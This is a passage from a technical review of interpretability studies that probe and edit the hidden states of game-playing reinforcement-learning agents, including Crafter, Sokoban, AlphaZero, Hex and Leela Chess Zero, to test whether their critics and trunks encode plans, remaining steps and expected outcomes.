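After reasoning, the neural network probe has the smallest average error but also the lowest R². R² squares the errors, so this probe was probably close most of the time and far off in a few cases. None of the scores is high, and some of the accuracy may come from detecting large grids, where paths tend to be longer. A baseline that predicts distance from the grid's size and wall density would show whether it does. Arghal and colleagues point out that the optimal value in these grids depends only on distance, so in a critic the same probe could succeed by decoding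 the value.

A larger probe predicted up to ten of the model's next moves. It predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after. Its best accuracy at predicting all of the first five moves correctly was 7.3%, using activations from before reasoning. Guessing each move at random would give 0.1%, but a rule such as "keep going in the same direction" would do better and be a more useful baseline.

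Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal, recorded the new activations and copied them into the original run. Copying them into a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them into all layers always did. The decoded position information seems to be present in many layers at once, so the other layers can compensate for a change in one.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) predicted an agent's location much further ahead. Their agents forage on a 96 × 96 grid, where food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. Predators roam the grid, and the agent gets a new map whenever it dies. The agents have recurrent memory and learn with PPO. A recurrent network given the memory state predicted with high accuracy where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later.

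Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning. The agents do return to patches that they visited recently or that gave a lot of food, so they have somewhere definite to go. But they were also trained to report their current position, which puts location into the memory state whether or not they plan. A forager that spends a long time at each patch will often still be nearby 50 steps later, and a recurrent probe can extrapolate from the recent path. A fair test would compare this probe with one of the same kind that receives only past positions. Future position is also only indirectly related to reward. The patch the agent will eat from next would be a better label for an expected outcome, and it would be best to probe for it in the critic's own activations, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no analysis of the critic.

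### Editing a critic's input in Crafter

The October 2026 study by Naderi and colleagues is entirely about a critic. They used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft in which an agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making an iron pickaxe or eating a ripe plant. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. They trained an agent with PPO, froze it after 10 billion steps and ran it for 10,000 new episodes. The frozen agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only 35.0%.

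The critic's value estimate was high at the start of an episode and fell quickly as the agent collected its rewards. This decline is correct because each achievement gives a reward only once. In one episode, the agent had almost everything except the diamond by step 300, and the value then stayed close to zero until a diamond appeared around step 610. It is unclear how the critic infers how many rewards are left, since the network has no memory of earlier steps.

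Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory, which is part of the observation. An agent that carries iron tools must already have earned the rewards for wood, stone and iron. To test this, they took one observation from 20% and one from 80% of the way through each episode and swapped only their 12 inventory entries. The later inventory lowered the value of both observations in 89.1% of the 10,000 pairs.

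The value depends partly on how many rewards are left. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor they used, five rewards that arrive after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps have a total value of about 2.85. If only the first two are left, the value is 1.49. But the value doesn't determine the count. Two rewards after 5 and 10 steps have a total value of 1.86, and five rewards that all arrive after 100 steps have a total value of 1.83. A critic could therefore estimate the value well without containing a separate number for "rewards left", and the inventory experiment can't show whether it contains one.

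The experiment shows that the estimate depends on the inventory, not on the rewards that are actually left. Replacing the inventory in a late observation with an early one raised the estimated value, although the edit could not bring back rewards the agent had already earned. This is a sensible inference for a network without memory, since an agent with an empty inventory has usually earned little. The estimate is still too high, because it includes rewards the agent can't earn again.

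Five more experiments tested whether the value depends on what the agent can do with the objects around it.

| What changed | Expected result | States | As expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Value highest with both | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Value highest with both | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | Value higher for the ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water | Water adds most when health and water level are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
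| Cow (food) | Cow adds most when health and food level are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

The diamond experiment used states from just before the agent collected its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond and holding the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. It compared four versions of each state: the original, one with the pickaxe removed from the inventory, one with all visible diamonds replaced by stone, and one with both changes. It excluded states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe immediately. The iron experiment followed the same plan with a stone pickaxe. Random ranking by the critic would have put the expected version first in a quarter of the states.

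The expected order alone doesn't prove that the critic combines the two facts. Suppose a critic starts from 1.0 and adds 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe. Its value is highest, at 1.7, when both are present, yet it would add the same 0.5 for a diamond that the agent has no way to mine. Naderi and colleagues have other evidence against this simple rule. Additional items usually lower the value, and they report that a state with stone and a wood pickaxe typically has a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe. If the iron pickaxe also lowers the value when there is nothing to mine, a critic that only added up fixed amounts would value the diamond more highly without the pickaxe. The more direct test would be to compare how much the diamond adds in each case:

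$$\bigl[V(\text{diamond, pickaxe})-V(\text{no diamond, pickaxe})\bigr]-\bigl[V(\text{diamond, no pickaxe})-V(\text{no diamond, no pickaxe})\bigr]$$

The result is zero for the simple rule and positive if the diamond is worth more to an agent that can mine it.

The plant experiment changed only one square, from a ripe plant to an unripe one, and lowered the value by 0.652 on average. Eating the plant for the first time earns a reward of 1. The drop may be smaller than 1 partly because an unripe plant can ripen later, so the reward is delayed and uncertain but not lost.

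The water and food experiments do measure how much an object adds. For each combination of health *h* and water level *r*, Naderi and colleagues subtracted the value without visible water from the value with it:

$$\Delta(h,r)=V(h,r,\text{water})-V(h,r,\text{no water})$$

The test set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9. It required the difference to be positive at low health and low water, and larger there than in the other three cases. At low health, water was worth more to a thirsty agent than to one with a full water level in 98.47% of states. With the water level at 0, water was worth more at low health than at high health in 85.63% of states. The figures for cows were 99.82% and 83.53%. So the value depends more reliably on whether the agent needs the resource than on how close it is to dying.

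Naderi and colleagues also repeated tests on copies of the network from earlier in training. The results were noisy before the agent had ever collected the object, and the share of expected orderings rose once it began to succeed. This is consistent with the critic learning such rules from the rewards themselves.

The critic's low values late in an episode also fit what the agent did. In 69.0% of episodes it walked into lava, which ends the episode without further reward or penalty. Just before it did so, the value was negative 71.84% of the time, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted 99.2% of the time. When no achievements remain within reach, the agent can only lose health and perhaps recover it later. Losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, whereas ending the episode is worth zero. When Naderi and colleagues trained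 another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

### What the edits leave unknown

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. Their experiments show that the value responds to the right combinations of objects, tools and needs, but not that the critic simulates what will happen next. Learned rules for each kind of object could produce the same orderings. The diamond, iron and plant tests cover only objects that the agent was about to collect. It is still unknown whether the value reflects a diamond 30 steps away, or how the critic would represent the distance.

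The edits also can't show which variables the critic computes on the way to its output. A critic that keeps "a diamond that can be mined" and "a plant that can be eaten" apart would pass all the tests in the table, and so would one that merges them early into a single signal for "a reward of 1 is one step away".

Telling these critics apart requires reading the hidden states, but a poorly chosen label would make the probe's task too easy. For example, a linear probe can decode "the agent can mine the diamond in front of it" from the raw observation by giving one point for the diamond and one for the pickaxe and requiring two, so decoding it from the hidden states wouldn't show that the critic had worked it out. A better test would use value-matched states, some with a diamond within reach and others with a ripe plant, and check whether a probe can still separate them in the last layers.

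## Planned moves and remaining steps in Sokoban agents

In the Crafter experiments, researchers edited what a critic observes but did not read its hidden states. In agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers have used hidden states to decode the agent's future moves, the routes of its boxes and the critic's value. They then edited the activations that encode the routes and recorded what the agent did, but not what happened to the critic's value.

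### The puzzle and the network

The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on a board of 8 × 8 squares with walls. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their agent −0.1 for each step, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and another 10 for finishing the level. They used a discount factor of 0.97. Bush and colleagues list a step penalty of 0.01, with the same discount factor and other rewards.

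Both groups trained the same kind of recurrent network, a design from 2019. It has three layers, and each keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of activations for every square. At each step of the game, the network runs through all its layers three times before it acts. Nobody programmed it to search or gave it the rules. The last layer feeds into 256 further units, which the actor and the critic both use to compute their outputs.

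The actor and the critic therefore share the three layers. All the probes below read these layers, so the actor, the critic or both may use the information the probes find.

### Reading the route square by square

Bush and colleagues probed for the direction of the next push from each square, and also for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. The table gives the F1 scores for the second layer, averaged over the five classes.

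| Input to the probe | Agent's moves | Box moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden state, nine squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

None of these input baselines uses the whole board, but another experiment helps address this limitation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers while the board stayed the same. Over these passes, the decoded moves came to match the agent's later moves more closely. A probe that worked out the routes from a copy of the board would have done equally well at every pass, so the improvement must come from the network's own computation.

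The extra passes also improve play. In the 2024 study, six idle steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. Without idle steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors, but it needed three idle steps to do as well with 14-square corridors. One would expect this if the network extends its route by a few squares at each step and detects the problem only when the route reaches the corridor's entrance.

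### Editing the route

To test whether the decoded moves affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent, and in another 200 they were paths for a box. The unedited agent takes the short route. The researchers edited the agent's activations by adding the probe's weights for "never" at every square of the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that leads along it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

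Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of levels in the three layers, and edits to the box's route in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in about 30% of levels for the agent's path and in 4% to 32% for the box's route. The success rate for the agent's path varied greatly from one random vector to the next, so it is only a rough control.

In a further test without idle steps, the agent solved none of another 200 corridor levels. Adding the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it had failed. This result is harder to explain as damage to the network, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would rarely solve a puzzle.

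Taufeeque and colleagues used ordinary levels from a set chosen for its difficulty, and edited only the square where the agent, box or target currently was. For a probe with weights *p* and a hidden state *h*, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-p\cdot h)$$

If *p* is (3, 4) and *h* is (1, 1), the score is 7. To reach a score of 17, the edit adds 10/25 of *p* to *h*, which gives (2.2, 2.6). If the score is already above 17, nothing changes. For probes that choose among directions, the edit also sets the scores of the other classes to zero.

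| What the probe predicts | F1, out of 100 | Average effect on actions | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edit implied. Many edits to box routes failed where they would have pushed the box against a wall that it later had to leave. For the best case, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a dead end. But three independent tries, each with the average 49.3% chance of success, would succeed at least once 87% of the time. Extra tries alone could explain the rise to 82.5%,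 so it isn't evidence that dead ends caused the failures.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much editing the feature it decodes will change the agent's behaviour. The next box is only somewhat harder to decode than the direction of a push, yet editing it changed behaviour about a ninth as often. Editing the next target had even less effect, though the probe's F1 of 54.3 may not show much decoding. If the agent spent equally long with four, three, two and one targets empty, a rule that marked every empty target as next would have 40% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 57. Taufeeque and colleagues give no input baseline for this probe, so it may have learned little more than which targets are still empty.

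The network may use the information even if an edit has only a small effect. Editing the activations at one square leaves those at other squares encoding the old plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradiction caused some of the failures. The probe's weights may also be a poor direction for an edit, and a later study of the same network supports this.

### Routes in individual channels

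In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's output memory without probes and found that 59 of them hold parts of routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will be pushed to the right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network can therefore store the later push without disturbing the earlier one.

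They tested this classification by erasing what a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute those channels' activations from the latest observation. Erasing the memory of all 59 route channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing that of a random 37 route channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

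They then edited the channels directly. These scores can be compared with the best case for the probes, because an edit again counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions.

| What the experimenters edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|
| Box-route channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-route channels | 53.2% |
| Both | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% and 99.7% |
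| Earlier probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

For the agent's own moves, editing individual channels worked more than twice as often as editing with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. The score for the agent-route channels is probably too low, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was. The next-box and next-target probes may also have given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, but nobody has repeated those edits with individual channels.

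The high scores for the next-action channels are less relevant to an expected outcome because those channels hold only the next move, which the network extracts from the routes just before acting.

### The probe for the critic's value

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the critic's value, not the return the agent later collected. The probes therefore can't reveal anything about the future that the value doesn't already contain. A good score is expected in the last layer because the critic computes the value from it. Comparing different inputs to the probe is more informative.

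| Input to the value probe | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| All squares of the board | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0% to 79.2% |

Averaging reduces 6,400 activations per layer to 64 and removes all information about position on the board. Suppose a channel is 1 on the squares the agent will leave by moving right and 0 elsewhere. If there are 12 such squares, the channel's average over a grid of 100 squares (the board with its outer wall) is 0.12, which preserves the number of squares but not the route. Since the probe performed almost as well on these averages, the critic's value must depend mostly on totals of this kind.

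The scores for single squares are surprisingly high, given that the probe has to predict the value of the whole board from one square. The network's design probably helps, because at each step it feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back into every square.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes probably count, indirectly, the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost fully determines the value. This information is available, because their other probes decode the agent's route. The 2025 study similarly suggests that the critic counts active squares in the route channels. Neither study tested whether this counting occurs.

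### How the remaining steps nearly fix the value

The reward figures make the suggestion plausible. Suppose the agent will finish the level in *n* steps. The last step places the last box and earns 1 + 10 = 11, each step costs 0.1, and every other box earns 1 at the step $k_i$ at which it reaches its target. If the reward for the next step counts in full, the value is

$$V=11\,\gamma^{\,n-1}-0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}+\sum_i \gamma^{\,k_i-1}$$

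The median solution in the training levels takes 30 steps. If the agent places its boxes on steps 8, 16, 23 and 30, the value at the start is 4.50, which is the sum of 4.55 for the final reward, −2.00 for the steps and 1.95 for the other three boxes. The table shows how the value changes over the episode.

| Steps left | Boxes left | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 4.50 |
| 22 | 3 | 5.64 |
| 14 | 2 | 7.08 |
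| 7 | 1 | 8.52 |

A straight line based only on the number of steps left fits the values at all 30 steps with an R² of 0.97. Much of the remaining error comes from the value dropping by 0.6 to 0.7 when each of the first three boxes reaches a target, because the agent has then already received the reward for that box. As in the maze with a single goal, a probe could decode the remaining steps from this critic by doing little more than reading its value.

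The fit is worse across different levels. With 30 steps and only one box left, the value is 2.55 instead of 4.50. The rule fails completely once the agent has made a level unsolvable, when the value is about −3.1 with 90 steps until the time limit. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent then walks in circles until time runs out, so it steps on the same few squares many times. An agent one push from finishing also has few squares ahead of it, but its value is 10.9.

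A probe that only counted future squares would fail to distinguish these two situations. The value probes used the hard levels, where failures should be common, and still scored above 95%, so they probably used other information as well, possibly the number of boxes left. The 2024 study found a channel that marks unplaced boxes and empty targets with an F1 of 92.8, and its average over the board would supply that number. One could test this by predicting the critic's output from the true number of remaining steps, then from steps and boxes together, and comparing both scores with the probe's.

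### Rival routes without separate values

An agent that chooses between two routes could compute a value for each and take the one with the higher value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values by displaying the single-square value probe's predictions across the board, and found no pattern that matched different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

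The probe was not well suited to finding values for individual routes. Every square had the same label, the critic's value for the whole position, so the probe was never trained on the value of a route that the agent rejected. Its failure makes it less likely that the agent linearly encodes a separate critic value for each route, but gives little evidence about whether the agent compares routes in other ways.

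In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when two routes lead from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the shared square, and only the more strongly activated route stays active. When they removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

The strength of a route's activations doesn't measure its expected reward. In one test, a box had two possible routes, one of 7 squares and one of 13, and the experimenters filled in most of both in the network's memory before the episode began. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network thus seems to choose whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because routes grow at a fixed pace. If each push takes one step and the agent doesn't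 have to walk around the box, the formula above gives about 8.5 for the short route and 6.5 for the long one, so in the first case the network chose the route with the lower expected reward.

### The measurement nobody made

None of the three studies reports the critic's output after an edit to the route. Their interventions show that the actor uses the decoded moves, but not that the critic does, even though the two share a trunk. The 2025 study traces the action to the next-action channels. The number of remaining steps can't be inferred from the next move, so the critic must get it from other activations.

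The missing experiment could reuse Bush and colleagues' levels with a short and a long route. The researcher would apply the same edit before the agent moves and record the critic's value with and without it. Since the observation is the same, any difference comes from the edit. If the critic computes its value from the planned route, switching from 7 steps to 13 should lower the value by about 2 under the 2024 study's rewards. Switching between two routes of equal length should leave the value unchanged, as should replacing the edit with random vectors of the same size.

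A fall in value could still mean either that the critic follows the connected route or that it only adds up activity in the route channels. To test this, the researcher could activate those channels at a few squares in a corner that no box or planned path crosses. A critic that adds up activity would lower its value as if the agent had further to go, while one that follows the connected route would not.

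Examining the critic's value during the idle steps takes less work than the edits and could be done first. While the agent stands still, the board stays the same but the decoded route changes from pass to pass. If the value falls whenever the route gets longer and rises when it gets shorter, that would be a reason to try the edits.

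## Threats, material and game results in board-game networks

In Sokoban, every extra step reduces the agent's reward, so a critic's value depends heavily on how long the agent will take. Programs that play chess, Go and Hex usually get a single, undiscounted reward at the end of the game, so their critics estimate who will win but not how soon. Researchers have probed these networks for threats, material and future moves, using layers that the actor and critic share. When they edited activations, they recorded the effect on the chosen move but not on the critic's value.

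### One network, two outputs

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its chess network receives the current position and the seven before it, and passes them through 20 blocks of layers that form a shared trunk. Two heads take the last block's output. The policy head outputs a probability for each move, and the value head outputs a number between −1 and 1. During play, a search program uses the probabilities to help choose which moves to explore and the values to rate the resulting positions.

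Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, who studied a similar agent for the board game Hex, write the training loss as

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game for the player to move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess, 0 for a draw), and *v* is the value output. For each move *a*, the search gives the probability $\pi_a$ and the policy head gives the probability $p_a$. The last term penalises large weights.

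The first term trains the value towards the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, a difference that can be the same for different mixes of wins, draws and losses. Because the search chooses the moves in the training games, the value estimates results under search-guided play, which is often stronger than playing the policy head's first choice.

In regression networks that predict a single number, a weight penalty like this one made the layers collapse onto that prediction. AlphaZero's trunk can't collapse that far, because the policy head uses it to tell moves apart. The value head's own layers could collapse that far, but none of the studies below probed them.

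### What the chess probes recovered

In 2021, McGrath and colleagues fitted sparse linear probes to every block of AlphaZero's chess network, at many checkpoints over a million training steps. They used positions from recorded human games throughout, so a change in score between checkpoints reflects a change in the network. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to random targets.

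They took 93 labels from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function, and programmed another 116 themselves. Five of them show the range:

| Label | What it records | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Stockfish's rating of the mix of pieces, such as a bonus for having two bishops | The present position |
| Threats | Stockfish's rating of features such as undefended pieces | The present position |
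| Queen capture | Whether a player can take the opponent's queen | A possible next move |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | A possible future event |
| Next capture | Whether the next move in the recorded game captured a piece on a given square | An actual future event |

The mate-threat label is true even if the player can easily prevent the checkmate. The next-capture label records what actually happened, but a human made the move, so the label doesn't show what AlphaZero would have done. No label records who won the game.

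The best-known result concerns Stockfish's total score, which combines all its ratings into an estimate of which side is better. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after ten blocks predicted this score with an R² above 0.75. A high R² is to be expected, since the value head learns to estimate the same thing. Neither of the study's controls is a value-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the probes found beyond the value.

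McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions from the tenth block. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can omit such captures because its search goes deeper when pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's network may have to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, so its activations seem to reflect the coming capture. But twelve positions is a small sample, and the probe may have given weight to attacks on the queen because they usually accompany a better score.

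The probe's score for mate threats rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, including at the opponent's moves. This is plausible, because detecting a mate requires working out where the king could go and which pieces could defend it. But a player who faces a mate threat is more likely to lose, so part of the rise in the last blocks could come from the trunk encoding the value more clearly.

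The comparison with the raw board is weaker than it looks. McGrath and colleagues also probed for the difference in material between the two sides, counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This difference is a weighted sum of the raw input, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it exactly. Yet their probes predicted it only from trained networks, and did so better in later blocks.

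The penalty on the probe's weights can explain this. An exact probe of the raw board needs a weight for every type of piece on every square, and the absolute values of these weights sum to about 2,656. With the smallest penalty in the study, λ = 0.003, they would add about 8 to the loss. Players in recorded games are usually only a few points apart, so always guessing the average difference probably gives a lower total loss. A higher score in a later block may therefore mean that the network has concentrated the information in fewer activations, not that it has computed anything new.

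### Why threats and material become harder to read

In well-trained networks, the scores for Stockfish's ratings of threats, imbalance and middle-game material peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later blocks may use the information and then discard it, or may encode it nonlinearly.

A later block can erase a threat from the activations or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose one activation holds the material difference and another holds the value of a piece that White is about to win. If a later block keeps only their sum, no probe can recover the threat, because the total is 3 both when White is 2 points behind and about to win a rook and when White is 3 points ahead with nothing to win. Now suppose the block instead stores the threat as a positive number when White's king is safe and as a negative number when it isn't,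 and stores the king's safety in another activation. Recovering the threat then takes a small neural network, because a linear probe can't undo the change of sign.

A nonlinear probe would help distinguish these cases, but McGrath and colleagues fitted only linear ones. The penalty they used to fit the probes could also lower accuracy in later blocks if those blocks spread the information over more activations. They suspected this when threats were harder to decode than more specific labels, such as whether a player can capture the queen.

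AlphaZero's value output could depend on a threat that an early block detects and a later block converts into an estimate of who is winning. A researcher who probed only the last block might therefore wrongly conclude that threats have little effect on the value output.

### Predicting the value from chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues also reversed the direction of prediction. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they predicted AlphaZero's value *v* from a list of concepts $c_1,\dots,c_J$:

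$$\hat v=\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j c_j+b\Bigr)$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weights *w* and the offset *b* were chosen at each checkpoint to minimise the average absolute difference between $\hat v$ and *v* over 100,000 positions.

The first version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values chess books give the pieces.

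The second version used six Stockfish ratings, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. If material had a weight of 0.8 and king safety 0.3, a player one standard deviation ahead in material and half a standard deviation behind in king safety would have a predicted value of tanh(0.8 − 0.15), or 0.57. In the actual results, material gained weight first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (roughly, how many squares the pieces attack) followed from 32,000 steps. Space, which counts safe squares near the centre, gained weight late and stayed low, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

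Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between checkpoints before he saw the other results, and he described a similar order of learning. He thought that the network misjudged material at 16,000 steps, and that its main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His account supports the order of learning, although the games also involved search and the policy head.

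The regression's weights describe how the value head's output varies with concepts that Stockfish's code calculates from the board. The regression uses no activations, so it does not show that the value head computes its output from these concepts. A concept can also get weight because it usually occurs with another concept that affects the output. If a critic measured only mobility, a regression on piece counts would still give the queen a large weight, because a queen attacks many squares.

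Even together, the regression and the probes don't show that the value head uses a rating of threats. The rating can be decodable from the fifth block and help predict the value while the value head relies on something else that correlates with both. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. They explain that causation is difficult to test because changing one fact about a chess position often changes others, and changing the activations directly may produce a combination that never occurs in play.

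### Patterns in Hex and the moves that use them

Lovering and colleagues compared what probes could decode from a Hex agent with what the agent did. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Games can't end in a draw, so the agent's value output determines its predicted chance of winning. A value of 0.8, for example, means a 90% chance. Decoding the winner would therefore add little to that output, and the researchers probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn.

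The simplest pattern is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces. Seven of the patterns concern connections like this. The other two mark cells that neither player should fill, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. About half contained the pattern, and in the rest they moved its pieces to random places. In the "short-term" version, the pattern was already linked to the player's edges, so using it won the game, while in the "long-term" version it wasn't yet linked. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on these boards from its accuracy on the original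 boards.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. For the seven connecting patterns, the opponent attacked the connection, and the agent had to reply correctly or lose. For the other two, the agent played on from the position and failed if it filled a useless cell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting patterns to win, and the probes detected most of them well. The agent filled useless cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these cells also scored lower than most of the other probes.

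During training, performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues explain that the search finds a pattern by trying out moves, and the network later learns it by imitating the search. A program with search can therefore use a pattern that a linear probe can't yet detect in its network.

The agent may have recognised the pattern and still played the useless moves, because its training loss gives no bonus for winning quickly. In one example, most moves had values above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations.

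A win on the next move and a win six moves later both have a value near 1, so the number of moves left can't be read from the value. This makes it a good label for probing a critic, but Lovering and colleagues did not probe for it.

Short-term patterns were easiest to decode in the last layers and long-term ones in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because short-term patterns need information from the whole board or bear directly on the next move. The position's value may also contribute, because the pattern in a short-term board completes a winning connection, and moving its pieces usually breaks that connection. A probe could therefore tell boards with the pattern from altered boards by detecting who is winning. Nobody tested this with a baseline that uses only the value.

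The behavioural tests scored the agent's moves, not its value estimates. Lovering and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not causally test whether the agent misuses a pattern on boards where the probe fails to find it.

### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

More recent studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, have decoded moves that had not yet been played. The version they use has a 15-layer trunk with 768 activations for each square. One of its two heads chooses the move, and the other outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

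Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy head solves but a much smaller network doesn't. Each has one best line: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third. Their main probe predicts the square $t_3$ where the third move ends from the square $t_1$ where the first one ends. Apart from a constant that cancels out, it is

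$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}\bigr)$$

where $h_y$ is the hidden state of square *y*. The learned matrices *U* and *V* reduce the hidden states of the two squares to 32 numbers each. The probe multiplies these numbers pairwise and adds the products to get a score for each square, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities.

The probe found the right square in 92% of unseen puzzles after the twelfth layer, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe is unlikely to have solved the puzzles itself, because it has only about 49,000 weights, and even the smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves in these puzzles a probability of at most 10%. The label also fits what Leela would do, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela's policy head gave each of the player's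 moves a probability of at least 50% once the position arose.

The researchers then replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, on the square where the third move ends, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they found the most influential of the 61 squares that played no special role in each puzzle, and its average effect was 0.55. This shows that the policy output uses information about the third move. The researchers did not measure the effect on the value output, although it is computed from the same trunk.

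*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the probes to the seventh move. Accuracy fell with distance, but even for the seventh move it was higher than that of probes on a randomly initialised network. Accuracy also dropped sharply in the last layer, much as threats became harder to decode in AlphaZero's later blocks. Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads rely mainly on the next move. For the value head this is a conjecture, because the interventions measured only the odds of moves.

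Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two lines were roughly equally good and Leela's policy was split almost evenly between them. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which suggests that the network represents both lines. These puzzles resemble the junction between the gem and the coin, because one can't tell from the value which line will follow. They would be useful for testing whether the value head's own layers represent the two lines differently.

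A network can also represent a winning line internally but output a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of every layer through Leela's policy head to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Probes could still decode the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

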